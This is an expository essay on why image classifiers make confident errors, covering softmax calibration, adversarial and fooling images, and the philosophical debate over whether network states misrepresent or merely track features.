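# Representational and non-representational explanations of confident errors in machine vision

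## What a confident error is and what the dispute is about

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "panda" or "tabby cat", along with a probability for that label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are layered calculations whose numerical settings come from training on a large collection of labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs that resemble the training collection, but they also make confident errors, in which the label is plainly wrong and its probability is close to 100%. "Confidence" here means only the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it outputs.

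Two explanations of these errors compete. On the representational explanation, the network gives the wrong label because one of its internal states represents something false, such as that the picture shows a gibbon when it shows a panda. On the non-representational explanation, the network responds as it always does to properties that are present in the image and that were correlated with the label "gibbon" during training. This produces the error without any internal state being true or false of anything.

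### From pixels to a probability

A digital photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which the network transforms layer by layer. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes a simple design in which each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Convolutional networks, used in many of the classic experiments on images, do the same arithmetic but connect each unit only to a small patch of the previous layer and reuse the same weights across the picture.

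Training sets the weights without anyone writing down what a panda looks like. It runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap.

The activations of one layer form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in the layer's activation space, where each unit has its own dimension. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the usual account of a trained classifier, in which early layers may work as edge detectors while later layers become sensitive to parts of objects.

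The classifier's last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each of its classes. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 9 for "gibbon", 4 for "panda" and 2 for "bear". Then e⁹ is about 8,103, e⁴ about 55 and e² about 7, so the probability of "gibbon" is 8,103 / (8,103 + 55 + 7), or about 99.2%. "Panda" gets 0.7% and "bear" 0.1%.

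The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −1, −6 and −8 would give the same probabilities. The 99.2% therefore measures only how far the top score is ahead of the others, not whether it was high by any outside standard. The exponential also turns modest leads into near-certainty. A lead of 5 puts the odds between two classes at about 148 to 1, and a lead of 10 puts them at about 22,000 to 1. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, a picture of something not on the list still has the full 100% divided among wrong labels.

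### Confidence and the chance of being right

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that labels given with 99.2% confidence are right 992 times in 1,000. Following the usual definition, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) writes this condition as P(label correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. The softmax does not guarantee calibration. The usual measure of training error on a photograph keeps falling as the correct class's lead over the others grows, even after the label is right, so training can keep increasing that lead.

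If we divide the three logits above by 2, giving 4.5, 2 and 1, the softmax returns 89.9% for "gibbon" instead of 99.2%. The confidence drops, but the label stays the same because the ranking of the classes does, and nothing in the earlier layers changes. Researchers use this division, called temperature scaling, to correct a network's confidence. They choose the single divisor, the temperature, that best fits confidence to accuracy on a set of held-out images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had been getting worse as accuracy improved, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

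The networks of that period were overconfident, but more recent measurements do not support the many accounts that still treat overconfidence as a fixed trait of neural networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three that it classes as current (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in a thousand classes. It measures expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct labels, and averaging the gaps. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images, with a calibration error of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an error of 0.038. ConvNeXt was therefore more accurate but worse calibrated. Like the other newer networks,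 it was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its confidence suggested. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error to 0.016.

Networks become more confident relative to their accuracy on images that differ from the training data. On such images, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones went from underconfident to roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident. Correcting confidence with temperature scaling fitted to ordinary photographs can also make calibration worse, as it did for EVA on the most heavily corrupted images, where the calibration error rose by 0.034.

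Other models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, label an image by comparing it with written captions. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), their raw similarity scores yield nearly uniform probabilities, which is extreme underconfidence. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, can state a confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found systematic overconfidence in these statements, with calibration errors above 0.25 in most settings, both for models tuned to follow instructions and for those built to reason in text. A confidence stated in words is a different quantity from a softmax probability, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

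Calibration describes average accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. If it gives 99% confidence on each of ten thousand images, it will mislabel about a hundred of them, and each of those errors needs an explanation. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances* therefore applied temperature scaling to its classifiers before searching for high-confidence mistakes, which made the mistakes it found less likely to be due only to badly scaled confidence scores.

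### Three kinds of error

The best-known confident error involves a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shifted it in that direction by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same as the old one to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern was not itself a picture of a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the pattern alone. An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model mislabels it.

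*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports a different kind of error, made on "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled an image with the cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. That is well short of near-total confidence, so the example is relevant here more for the kind of explanation it suggests than for how confident the model was.

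It is also less clear that the label is an error. The picture contains elephant skin, and the human volunteers were told there was no right or wrong answer. They overwhelmingly went by shape, and calling "elephant" a mistake treats their choices as the standard. Whether such images isolate texture at all is disputed, since *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the supposed texture includes colour and pieces of local shape.

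Finally, a picture may show no recognisable object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that networks would score highly for a given class. They used evolutionary algorithms and a method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen score. The resulting pictures were unrecognisable to people, but networks labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. In one example, what looks like white-noise static was labelled "lion". These are extreme cases of out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the model's training data. The networks had no "none of these" option, so some class had to come first, but this doesn't explain why one class came first by so wide a margin.

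### Two meanings of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" all the time, mostly without philosophical intent. Landau and Keren describe a representation in this sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. The activations of any layer qualify. Nobody doubts that image classifiers contain representations in this sense, but that alone implies nothing about their errors.

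Philosophers usually also require a representation to have accuracy conditions, which means that the world must be a certain way for the representation to be accurate, and might not be that way. Landau and Keren stress that varying with something in the world is not enough to make a state a representation. The state must also play the right sort of role in the system that contains it.

A representation has a vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, and a content, the condition that must hold for the representation to be accurate. On a map, the vehicle might be an ink line, and its content that a river runs between two towns. If the river has since dried up, the line misrepresents the land, although the ink has not changed. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for researchers who study the insides of AI models, applies this distinction to image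 classifiers. Candidate vehicles are the activations of particular units, or regions and directions in activation space, and candidate contents are things like dog heads, curves, or having fur.

The essay also clears up a confusion over the word "feature", which well-known papers use for both something inside the network and something in the picture. It is safer to use "feature" only for a property of the input, or a function computed from it, that can affect the output, and to call the inner state a "vehicle".

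Tracking is more than bare activation but less than content. An internal state tracks something in the input or the world when it reliably covaries with it. For example, a unit tracks fur if its activation rises when there is fur in the picture and falls when there is none. A state can track something without being about it, as heart rate tracks excitement and a leaf's greenness tracks past sunlight. Misrepresentation requires content, because a state misrepresents only when its content is inaccurate. Duede notes that every misrepresentation is still a representation, only a bad one. Anyone who denies that a network's internal states have content must therefore describe the panda error as something other than misrepresentation.

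That denial does not apply to the output label. People read the last layer's numbers as standing for pandas and gibbons, and on that reading "gibbon" is false of the photograph. The dispute is about whether the states between the image and the label represent anything.

### Information carried, usable and used

Whether the network represents the panda has more than one answer, partly because researchers apply different tests for representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these tests into three levels. It does not rank them, because each suits different research.

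At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and it carries information about anything it statistically depends on. Every layer of a classifier therefore represents the input image. But Level 1 has no principle for picking out misrepresentations. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual scene. She reaches to the left for things on her right, and one wants to say that her visual system has their positions wrong. Yet her inner states depend on the scene just as strongly as anyone else's, so information alone gives no basis for saying that they misrepresent it. Likewise, the activations produced by the altered panda image depend on its pixels as systematically as those produced by any other image.

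Level 2 concerns whether the information is usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that some later process could read. The standard test is to train a simple decoder, often one that only computes a weighted sum, to recover a property from a layer's activations. The retina's output contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but a weighted sum can't extract it until further processing has reformatted it. Misrepresentation becomes possible at this level because the system now has a task it can fail at. If a brain area's function is to register faces and it responds to an electric socket as it would to a face, one can say that it misrepresents the socket as a face. At Level 1, the same response would correctly represent "face or face-like object". The weakness of Level 2 is that the researcher chooses the task and the decoder, and a different choice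 may lead to a different conclusion about what the state represents.

A state can carry readable information that the system never uses. Level 3 therefore counts only states that the system uses, meaning that they causally affect what happens later. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguished how much shape information an ImageNet-trained network contains from how much shape contributes to its classifications. Only shape information that affects the classifications would satisfy Level 3. A state misrepresents at this level when it affects later events as if something were true that is not, like the inner state that makes someone reach for an object that isn't there.

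Showing that a state causally influences behaviour still does not settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues compare two ways of disturbing a frog's prey-catching. A stroke might alter the behaviour, and so might stimulating just the right neurons to make the frog hallucinate a worm. Both act through the brain, but only the hallucination alters the behaviour because of what the state represents. Telling the two apart requires a hypothesis about the frog's goals and what each part of the system contributes to them, in addition to evidence that the state lies on the causal path.

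### Where the two sides part

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an error whose explanation is open to dispute. An expert used a visualisation tool to compare a network's activations for a normal picture of a panda with those for an adversarial version, which the network labelled as a monkey. Units covering the region of the ear were active for the normal picture but not for the adversarial one. The expert conjectured that the network failed to classify the animal as a panda because it failed to detect the ear.

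Both sides can accept the measurements. They can also accept the causal story, if further tests confirm it, that altered pixels changed the activations in certain units, which changed the sums in later layers and gave the monkey class the highest score. They can agree that the confidence is high because the softmax turns any large lead into a probability near 100%. They disagree over the phrase "failure to detect the ear", and more generally over whether citing representational content adds anything to the explanation.

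A defender of content will reply that a list of activations doesn't explain why it mattered that those units were inactive. It mattered because the units represent ears, an ear was present, and the rest of the network relies on those units for information about ears. This explanation covers the network's successes as well as its failures, and it would also apply to another network in which different units do the same job.

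An opponent of the representational explanation can accept nearly all of this and describe it in terms of tracking. In training, the units' activations correlated with ear-like patterns, and ear-like patterns correlated with the label "panda". The alteration broke the first correlation. On this account, the features the units respond to and how those features correlated with labels in the training data fully explain the error.

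The disagreement is therefore about whether anything makes the units' lack of response to an ear a mistake on their part, rather than a departure from their usual pattern of response. Theories of what fixes content try to supply a standard for what counts as a mistake. If one of them does so for image classifiers, and if the resulting contents help to predict or correct errors that an account based on tracking would miss, then content belongs in the explanation. Otherwise the correlations and the arithmetic are explanation enough.

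## The view that the network misrepresents the image

An internal state can misrepresent an image only if something determines what the state is about, independently of whatever activates it on a given occasion. Philosophers have tried to identify what this is since the 1970s, mostly with people and animals in mind. According to the most developed proposals, it is the state's function, meaning what evolution, learning or design shaped the state to do. Training shapes a classifier too, so these proposals may apply to image recognition.

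### Why causes alone cannot make a state wrong

On the simplest theory of content, a state is about whatever causes it. Smoke means fire in roughly this sense, and a brain state regularly caused by dogs would be about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and a 1981 book by Fred Dretske, who replaced causation with a relation derived from the mathematical theory of information. Causal theories suit neural networks because researchers can measure which images activate a unit.

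The causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose that a state in someone's brain usually occurs when she sees a horse, and that one night a cow outside her window sets it off. The natural description is that she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows at night are now among the causes of the state, so on the causal theory it means "horse or cow at night", and it is accurate. The same reasoning would make any error accurate, because whatever caused the error would become part of what the state means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement built with "or". Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984.

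For the altered panda photograph, the causal theory implies that the state behind the label "gibbon" means "gibbon, or panda with this pattern added", so no internal state has misrepresented anything. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result that makes this problem worse for large models. The number of possible accidental correlations between activations and a given property grows with the size of the model, so there are more candidate contents under a theory that relies on correlation.

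Stampe's remedy was to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. For a classifier, normal conditions might be photographs like those in the training set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons this is not enough. Even in good light, a dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so the state might be about retinal images. It might also mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Even if it does mean "dog" in good light, we still need a reason why it keeps that meaning in the dark, which is when the mistakes happen. This last problem matters most for confident errors, since adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs are abnormal by definition.

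### Function as a source of error

Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we call its stopping a failure. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help anyone's ancestors survive, so a heart that pumped silently would not be failing at anything. Similarly, if a state has the function of registering horses, it malfunctions, and so misrepresents, when a cow sets it off.

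Ruth Millikan developed an evolutionary version in 1984. As Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, her account bases a signal's meaning on how its user reacts to it and on the conditions under which those reactions helped earlier generations. A honeybee that has found nectar dances when it returns, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. If flights after one particular dance succeeded over the generations because there was nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, then the dance means that there is nectar there, even on a day when someone has mown the flowers.

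The units of an image classifier could get their content from learning rather than evolution. In Dretske's 1988 theory, an animal reaches right when a light comes on, finds a peanut there, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time. The habit formed because the light indicated a peanut on the right, so the inner state that now links light to movement represents that a peanut is there. If the light later comes on without a peanut, the state is false. Supervised training resembles this process because it adjusts weights according to whether they led to the correct label.

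Some kinds of learning give a state only a vague function. Shea imagines a general pattern-learning mechanism that picks up the song of a loon. The mechanism's purpose doesn't settle whether the new state should track loons, one individual loon, or a pattern of sound. Feedback on behaviour can narrow this down. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on labels more plausibly has specific contents than a network that only learns to fill in missing parts of unlabelled pictures.

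*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the argument to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Interpretability researchers often search for a direction in activation space that is active if and only if, for example, a horse is present. Wentworth points out that a network's horse state may sometimes respond to cows at night. A researcher who relies on correlation would then conclude that the state represents a mixture of unrelated things, when it may be a horse state that is sometimes wrong. Distinguishing the two would require asking what training optimised the state to do, as well as what it responds to now. Wentworth does not claim that this appeal to function is the right answer. He uses it to show that the problem, which purely correlational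 methods do not try to solve, has possible answers.

### How content could explain success and failure

Shea's theory drops the requirement that a separate part of the system use the representation, because brains rarely have such clearly separate parts. It starts from "task functions", which are outcomes that the whole system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. The system's history must also explain why it produces that outcome. Natural selection or learning from feedback may have stabilised it, it may have helped an organism stay alive, or someone may have designed the system to produce it. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs its task function.

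Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that runs along a line to a charging point. Suppose the charger is at position 10. One internal register rises with the machine's position, a second holds the fixed value 10, and the difference between them drives the wheels until it reaches zero. At position 4 the difference is 6, so the machine moves forward. If interference adds 3 to the first register, that register reads 10 when the machine is at position 7, so the machine stops there, short of the charger.

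One can explain this stop entirely by the chain of signals from sensor to register to wheels. Shea calls this a factorised explanation, and grants that one is always available and that content plays no part in it. Every component after the register responded normally to the value it received. But this explanation leaves out that the machine failed, and that it failed because the register misrepresented the machine's position. Shea holds that content explains this further fact, which is about how the machine interacts with its surroundings. Content also groups episodes that have little in common physically, such as reaching the charger from the left, from the right, or after a push. A rifle's firing pin shows no such pattern, because each pull of the trigger produces the same short chain of events.

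On ordinary photographs, an image classifier appears to meet Shea's conditions. Wolves seen from the front, from the side or through fog produce very different grids of pixels, and the network gives them all the same label. Its designers intended this behaviour, and feedback during training shaped it. However, the classifier is a weaker example than the machine, because it only outputs a label and has no variety of actions leading to one result. Adversarial examples also show that the outcome is less robust than performance on ordinary photographs suggests. Shea allows robustness to come in degrees, and he expects content to explain less as robustness falls.

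His theory also predicts how errors spread. In a system that first registers the colour and motion of small patches and then computes how whole surfaces move, a mistake about a patch will probably cause a mistake about the surface. If signals run only forward, a mistake that arises at the later stage doesn't affect how the system registers the patches. Likewise, if a classifier has a state that wrongly registers "no ear" in a picture of a panda, later states that concern the head or the whole animal should be wrong too.

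This prediction counts against Shea's target, the view that content is only a convenient summary of a system's behaviour. It doesn't count against an explanation in terms of tracking, because the network's wiring already gives reason to expect that a change in one layer will affect later layers and not earlier ones. To improve on the tracking explanation, a defender of content needs the more specific claim that the later errors make sense given the false content. For instance, the network should treat the panda as it treats animals that really have no visible ears. Experimenters can test this by altering the network's internal states directly.

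### Finding the state that misrepresents

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to identify a misrepresentation, and these can pick out different parts of the same network. One way is to start from the task and look for a state that responds to the wrong thing, as with the electric socket registered as a face. In a classifier meant to tell cats from other animals, a state that normally responds to cats would misrepresent a raccoon that activated it.

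If we start from the format, the error comes from the limits of the decoder that reads the state. Suppose that faces and face-like objects produce different patterns of activity, but only a curved boundary separates the two groups completely. A decoder that computes a weighted sum can draw only a straight boundary, so even the best one will put some objects on the wrong side. Baker and colleagues count those cases as misrepresentations. Brain researchers have to assume a decoder, but a classifier's last layer does compute weighted sums, so the boundary is known.

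Both approaches explain how a type of error could occur. To explain a particular error, Baker and colleagues examine the states that the system used and look for the one that caused the error. For the altered panda image, that is whichever state raised the score for "gibbon".

They also describe a kind of error they call misuse. Their example is the wearer of prism glasses, whose visual system still carries good information about where things are, but that information guides her arm wrongly. A classifier could fail in the same way if its later layers contained enough information to identify a panda but the last layer's weights turned that information into a high score for "gibbon". It would then be misleading to say that the network "saw" a gibbon. Which description fits a given error is an empirical question, and the wrong label and its probability are not enough to settle it.

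### Wolves in snow and flies in front of frogs

A state's function can make it wrong only if the function is specific enough. Suppose a network learns to tell wolves from huskies using 1,000 photographs of each, and every wolf stands in snow while no husky does. A rule that detects wolves and a rule that detects snow would both get all 2,000 photographs right, so the training history gives no reason to say that the resulting state has the function of detecting wolves rather than snow. If the network later labels a husky in snow "wolf" with near-total confidence, we cannot tell from that history alone whether the state has misrepresented the husky as a wolf or correctly registered snow.

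Now suppose that 950 of the wolves and 50 of the huskies stand in snow. The snow rule correctly labels 950 wolves and 950 huskies, which is 95% of the photographs, while the wolf rule correctly labels all of them. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A network that relies only on snow minimises its average loss by giving "wolf" a probability of 95% when there is snow and 5% when there is none. That loss is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.20. A network that can tell the animals apart can bring its loss close to zero. Training therefore favours the wolf rule, and this training history gives us a reason to call the state a wolf detector.

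The reason is not conclusive, because a network could achieve an equally low loss by relying on snow for most photographs and memorising the 100 exceptions. Still, the example shows that indeterminacy depends partly on the data, and that whoever collects the photographs can reduce it.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes a debate over what it responds to. Since nearly everyone is an expert at recognising faces, the area might respond to faces or to anything the viewer is an expert on. One study found that it also responded to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. Researchers separate such explanations by finding cases in which one property is present without the other, or by estimating statistically how much each one contributes to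 the response. Poldrack cautions that these methods work only for the properties researchers thought to include.

A photograph of a wolf on grass would separate the two rules in the same way, by revealing which property the trained network responds to. But it would not settle what the state represents, as a long dispute about frogs shows. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its normal surroundings are usually flies and therefore food. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) lists the main candidates for what the frog's detector represents: a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Philosophers can disagree about which is correct while agreeing about what makes the frog snap. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms set off frogs' prey-catching just as worms did. This is evidence about which features the frogs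 use, provided that their brains process such unnatural objects in the usual way, but it does not show whether the frogs misrepresented the cutouts as food or accurately represented them as worm-shaped.

Shea holds that the detector represents nutritious flying objects. Its correlation with small dark things helps explain how frogs get fed only with the added fact that such things tend to be nutritious, while its correlation with nutritious objects helps explain this directly. In Shea's account, only such "unmediated" correlations determine content. Karen Neander, in work on toads that Egan discusses, argues instead that the relevant cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus. This fits the finding that the cells do not respond to toad food that does not look like a moving worm.

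The two approaches differ on a network that has learned to rely on snow. If we take its task to be identifying wolves, Shea's definition implies that the internal state that correlates with snow represents a wolf, because this correlation helps only insofar as snow correlates with wolves. The state then misrepresents a husky in snow as a wolf. On an approach like Neander's, the state accurately represents snow, and the error arises when later layers use it to produce the label "wolf". This second explanation still involves content, but the content is true and a correlation in the training photographs accounts for the wrong label, so it is very close to the non-representational explanation.

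Egan thinks Shea's way of choosing between the candidates reflects the theorist's preferences. The detector's correlation with small dark things is as real as its correlation with food, and the frog benefits from both. The explanation that mentions food is simpler only because the theorist has already described the task as getting food. Shea replies that relations of causal dependence are objective and that other sciences rely on them too. Egan accepts that they are objective, but complains that there are too many of them and that nothing in the frog singles one out.

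The description of a classifier's task is less arbitrary, because someone built the network to identify wolves and chose the labels accordingly. This answers part of Egan's objection, but it makes the content of the network's states depend on what its builders wanted.

### Who sets the standard

In their dialogue, Wentworth and Petersen consider an image classifier that classifies a raccoon as a cat. Petersen says we can call this a misrepresentation only because we already think the network should pick out real cats. He compares it to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only because of how readers interpret it. Philosophers wanted to explain how a system could be wrong by its own standards, and he doubts that the classifier is.

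The loss only compares an output with the label on file, so it doesn't provide a standard that belongs to the network, even though training consists of reducing it. If someone has filed a husky under "wolf" by mistake, the network incurs a high loss for the correct answer. No one computes a loss for most of the pictures a network receives after training, so the loss alone doesn't make the label "gibbon" wrong for the altered panda. A defender of functions can fairly reply that functions apply to new cases, as the heart's function applies to each new beat. But the function "match the label on file" doesn't apply to a picture that has no label on file. Extending the standard to new pictures requires asking what label they ought to have, and that standard comes from the people who did the labelling.

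Shea's theory can be used to argue that a classifier has a function of its own even though people supplied its training labels. He describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The feedback depends on what the parent likes, but learning still gives the child's clapping its own function, which is to make the parent smile. If the same is true of a classifier, its function is to produce the labels people would give, which is not quite the same as identifying animals correctly.

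Design adds the function of identifying the animals. Shea counts design as a source of task functions, but he sets it aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. He also accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a function that does nothing for its survival. In a classifier, the functions from learning and from design conflict over mislabelled photographs. They don't conflict over the panda, because neither the people who labelled the training images nor the designers would have called it a gibbon. For most of the well-known confident errors, we reach the same verdict by either standard.

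The source of a network's content affects whether an error belongs to the network or only to our use of it. One reply to Petersen is that borrowed content is enough to explain why an artefact fails. The sign "%" means per cent only because people use it that way, but a misprinted "%" can still cause a real mistake. This reply works well for output labels, to which people have assigned meanings, but less well for a unit in a middle layer, to which nobody has. Shea's theory contributes most here because it derives the content of intermediate states from their part in achieving the overall task. Even if the designers set the task, what each state contributes to it is a fact about the network.

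A reader's comment published with the dialogue proposes a standard of error that doesn't depend on designers or functions. Someone who takes a cow for a horse is wrong if she then makes false predictions, for example about what she will see when she turns on a flashlight. If she expects a horse or a cow with equal probability, her state may mean "horse or cow at night". This gives a clear test for systems that make further predictions from what they recognise. A classifier that only outputs a label makes no such predictions, so its errors would have to count as something other than misrepresentation.

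### Systems without a history

If functions depend on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy would behave just as the person does, but it has no evolutionary past, so on Millikan's theory none of its states has content. Many philosophers take this as a reason to doubt that content depends on history. The same problem arises for classifiers. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained network, both networks would give the altered panda the same label with the same confidence, but on this theory only the trained one would misrepresent it.

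Shea accepts that a newly formed copy has no content, but argues that this is less strange than it sounds. He imagines a version of the charging machine assembled by an earthquake. At first it always moves to one point on the line, and then a random event makes it move to another. Before the machine has interacted with its surroundings, nothing makes the change a failure rather than a new success. Once reaching the first point has recharged it a few times, and so kept it working, that history provides a basis for calling the change a failure. On his theory, recent history is enough to establish content, so a copy of a person would begin to acquire contents soon after it began to act and learn.

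This answer helps less with a classifier whose weights no longer change. A copy of such a network that arose by chance would not learn from feedback, and it would not be an organism trying to stay alive. It would acquire functions only if someone retrained it or started using it for a purpose. Defenders of Shea's theory can accept that result, since the theory concerns what counts as an error, not what the network will do next. But the result confirms that we can predict a classifier's output from its weights and the image without knowing whether its states have content.

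### Whether content does any work in the explanation

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that Shea compares explanations that use representational content with too weak an alternative. A step-by-step list of physical causes will always miss large-scale patterns, just as describing a table's molecules reveals little about tables in general. It doesn't follow that only content can capture those patterns. One alternative she mentions is dynamical systems theory, which describes mathematically how a system and its environment change together, without using internal representations.

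Salay also accuses Shea of confusing what a state is for with what makes things happen. A bear overeats in autumn, and hibernation explains why bears do this, but the coming winter does not cause the bear to eat. Similarly, saying that a network has learned what a dog is makes its arithmetic easier to understand, but the image and the arithmetic still produce the output. She adds that robustness cannot distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely behaves as if it did. Two classifiers might have the same design, and one might cope with noisy images only because its training included some. She finds it implausible that this difference would give one of them contents that the other lacks.

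Part of Salay's objection does not apply to Shea's view. Shea agrees that only physical properties cause anything inside a system, so his account does not require content to be a cause. He also does not treat robustness as sufficient, since an outcome must have the right history or come from design as well, and Salay explicitly leaves his notion of a stabilised function out of her discussion. Her point about the weak rival is harder to answer. An explanation of the panda error in terms of tracking does not list every multiplication in the network, so Shea's case against step-by-step explanations does not apply to it.

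Egan makes the same point using Shea's own theory. On his view, a state gets its content entirely from facts about correlations, internal processing and past feedback. Those facts already explain why the system usually succeeds and sometimes fails. Egan argues that saying the state "represents" an ear is shorthand for some of them, useful to researchers but not essential to the explanation. Shea replies that this concedes all he needs, because if those facts exist and together explain success and failure, then content exists, and he and Egan disagree only about a word.

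Egan denies that the dispute is only verbal, and for confident errors it concerns more than the choice of word. If "represents an ear" is shorthand for a correlation and a training history, anyone who knows both can explain the error without the phrase. They can also choose a different shorthand when the correlation was with snow as much as with wolves. Some philosophers therefore accept that training gives a state a target it can miss, but deny that this gives the state content.

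## The view that the network tracks features without content

In their 2012 book *Radicalizing enactivism*, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued that an animal's responses can have targets without having content. Enactivist theories explain perception and thought by how an organism interacts with its surroundings. In Hutto and Myin's radical version, basic perception and thought have no content, and content appears only in creatures that have language and other shared symbols. They wrote about minds, but their central argument applies to any state that someone credits with content because of what it responds to, including a state of an image classifier.

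### Why covariation is not content

If we know that a unit tracks fur, we can predict when it will be active, but Hutto and Myin argue that we still know nothing about what its activity means. Roberts (2013), in a review that shares the title of their book, *Radicalizing Enactivism*, explains that they think a reliable correspondence explains only when a state occurs. For the state to have content, it must also be capable of being true or false, and they hold that no amount of reliability is enough for that. They call the task of explaining truth, reference and accuracy in terms that natural science accepts the Hard Problem of Content.

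Some cells early in the brain's visual processing respond to a bright patch beside a darker one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell's activity covaries with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a small element of surface texture. As with the frog's detector, the correlations alone do not determine which of these the cell represents. The same is true of the edge-detecting units in a classifier's early layers.

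The word "information" can hide the gap between covariation and content. Hutto and Myin argue that if information is only covariation, carrying it is not enough to give a state content. If information is something more, they argue, then it is a part of nature that science cannot reduce to anything else, which few people who study neural networks would want to assume.

The appeal to function does not persuade them either. According to Roberts, they sort theories of function by how much each relies on covariation and how much on the processes that use the state. Theories that rely on covariation inherit its problem, because the world contains no ready-made meanings for an animal to pick up. Theories that rely on use have trouble explaining how content presents its object under a particular description. Someone can believe that a wolf is nearby without believing that a member of *Canis lupus*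 is nearby. Natural selection does not separate such descriptions, since a frog that catches flies eats equally well however a biologist describes the flies.

Training doesn't separate a response to wolves from a response to *Canis lupus* either, because no photograph can distinguish the two and the loss is the same under both descriptions. A defender of content can reasonably reply that the panda error doesn't call for such fine distinctions, because a state that means "gibbon" under any description is false of a panda.

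In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) argues that existing theories solved this problem long ago by using more than covariation. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard, because they accept that language has content without holding it to the tests they set for simpler minds. If they applied the same tests to both, he argues, they would have to accept content in simple minds or give up meaning altogether. Roberts finds their negative argument largely compelling but similarly complains that they explain too little about the content of language.

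Roberts also notes that the book does not discuss a well-known proposal by Jerry Fodor. Fodor's proposal is that a state means "horse" and not "cow" if cows trigger it only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows did not. This would allow for error without appealing to function. Roberts suspects that Hutto and Myin think their objection to covariation also covers Fodor's theory, but they would need to show that it does.

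### Directed at something, but not true or false of it

Hutto and Myin hold that natural selection or learning gives an animal's response a target, which a mere correlation lacks. The frog's snap is directed at flies because snapping at flies fed its ancestors, and a snap at a lead pellet misses that target. But on their view no state inside the frog has the content "that is a fly", so none is false when the frog swallows the pellet.

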